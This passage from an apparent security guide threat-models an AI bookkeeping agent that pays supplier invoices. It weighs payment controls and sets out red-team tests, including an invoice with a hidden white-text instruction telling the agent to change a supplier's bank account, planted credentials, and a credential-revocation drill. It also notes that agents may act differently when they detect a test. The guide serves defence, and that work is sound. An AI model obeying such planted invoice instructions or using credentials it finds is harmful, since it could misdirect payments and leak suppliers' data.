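B is clearly better than A for this firm. It takes two extra hours a month, which cost $60 at $30 an hour, or $720 a year, and it lowers the maximum loss by $170,000. The extra cost is worth paying if B prevents the loss of the whole account at least once every 236 years. The firm guesses that the risk is far higher than that, and B would still be better if the guess were ten times too high.

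The choice between B and C is closer. C costs another $105 a month, or $1,260 a year, so to break even it would have to prevent a full $10,000 loss about once every eight years. In B the bank pays only known suppliers, who will often return money they received by mistake. A rule in the accounting system that rejects repeated invoice numbers would also prevent many duplicate payments at almost no cost. C makes more sense for a firm that often pays new suppliers or whose payments are hard to recover. Its benefit also depends on the person approving the batch actually reading it, and the firm has little reason to assume that, given the evidence on approvals.

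A less obvious weakness of B is that the cap leaves the largest bills for a person to pay, possibly to an account number that the agent has changed. The agent therefore shouldn't have permission to edit suppliers' bank details, and the payee list should also cover payments that people make.

### Residual risk and when to revise the model

For each remaining risk, the firm records what could still happen, which controls limit it, who accepted it and when that person will look at it again. With configuration B, the list would include:

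- a wrong payment to a genuine supplier, up to $10,000 before anyone notices;
- a convincing forged letter that persuades the bookkeeper to add a fraudster as a payee;
- an injected instruction that makes the agent reveal mail or suppliers' bank details;
- an approved skill with a flaw that the reviewer overlooked.

The owner can accept the risk of losing the firm's $10,000, but can't accept the risk of a leak on the suppliers' behalf. Giving the agent a mailbox that receives only invoices and blocking web access it doesn't need would make a leak less likely.

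A threat model describes a system on one date. The procurement agent in the six agencies' scenario had excessive access partly because its owners had checked its permissions only when they deployed it. The bookkeeping firm should revise its model after any of these events:

- **A new or updated skill.** The firm redraws the data flows and applies the trifecta and Rule of Two tests again.
- **A new credential or wider permission.** The firm works out the agent's effective authority and the maximum loss again.
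- **A new model version.** The diagram stays the same, but the new model may respond differently to planted instructions, so the firm repeats its tests.
- **A change to the harness, the bank's limits or the people who supervise.** A software upgrade may reset a protective setting, and a new employee may not know to phone suppliers.
- **An incident or near miss.** A duplicate payment that the bank happened to reject still shows that the path is open.

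Published threat models need the same attention. After ClawHub added more scanning, OpenClaw lowered its rating of the remaining risk of malicious skills from critical to high. Its current threat model lists a minimum age of 14 days for a publisher's GitHub account, while its page on ClawHub lists a week. The difference is minor, but it shows how soon a copied description can stop matching the software.

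### Checking the model

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to base tests on their threat models and to rehearse detecting and containing a compromised agent. OpenClaw's `openclaw security audit --deep` command can find some configuration mistakes, such as a gateway open to the network. Huang warns that part of this check may fail silently when it can't reach the gateway. A report without warnings therefore doesn't prove the system is safe, and the firm also needs to test its own attack paths.

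**Planted credentials.** The firm creates a few passwords and keys that open nothing valuable but raise an alert when anyone tries them. It puts one in a notes file, one in an old email and one in a configuration file, then lets the agent's accounting token expire during an ordinary task. An alert shows that the agent, or a skill, found a credential and tried to use it. The absence of an alert is weaker evidence, because an agent that ignores the planted credentials in 20 trials could still have a true rate of using them of about 14%. Agents may also behave differently when they detect a test, as the six agencies point out. File-access logs show whether the agent opened the file, even if it never tried the password.

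To simulate a malicious invoice, the firm sets up a test supplier and a second bank account of its own, then emails an invoice with an instruction in white text telling the agent to change the supplier's account number. It tries several wordings, and also sends at least one invoice that openly announces new bank details, to test whether the bookkeeper phones the supplier to confirm them.

A good model may ignore all the hidden instructions, which would leave the later controls untested. Someone should therefore use the agent's login to submit the forbidden change and a $1 payment to the unlisted account directly. If the bank makes that payment, the payee list does not work. Submitting a $1 payment to an approved test payee twice for the same invoice tests the rule against duplicates.

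In a timed revocation drill, an employee copies the agent's credentials to a second computer and announces a theft. The other employees then stop the agent, end its bank session, withdraw its mailbox access and delete its accounting key. They time each service until the copied credential fails on the second computer, because signing out on the first may leave the copy working. Afterwards the firm replaces every credential used in the drill and deletes the copies.

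The firm should use the result when it calculates the maximum loss. Suppose it needs two days to notice a fraud and can reach the bank only during office hours. If it notices at 6 pm on Friday and the bank's phone line opens at 9 am on Monday, the attacker has another 63 hours. With a $5,000 daily cap and payments that run through the weekend, the maximum loss rises from $10,000 to about $23,000. The firm should therefore run one of its drills on a Friday evening.
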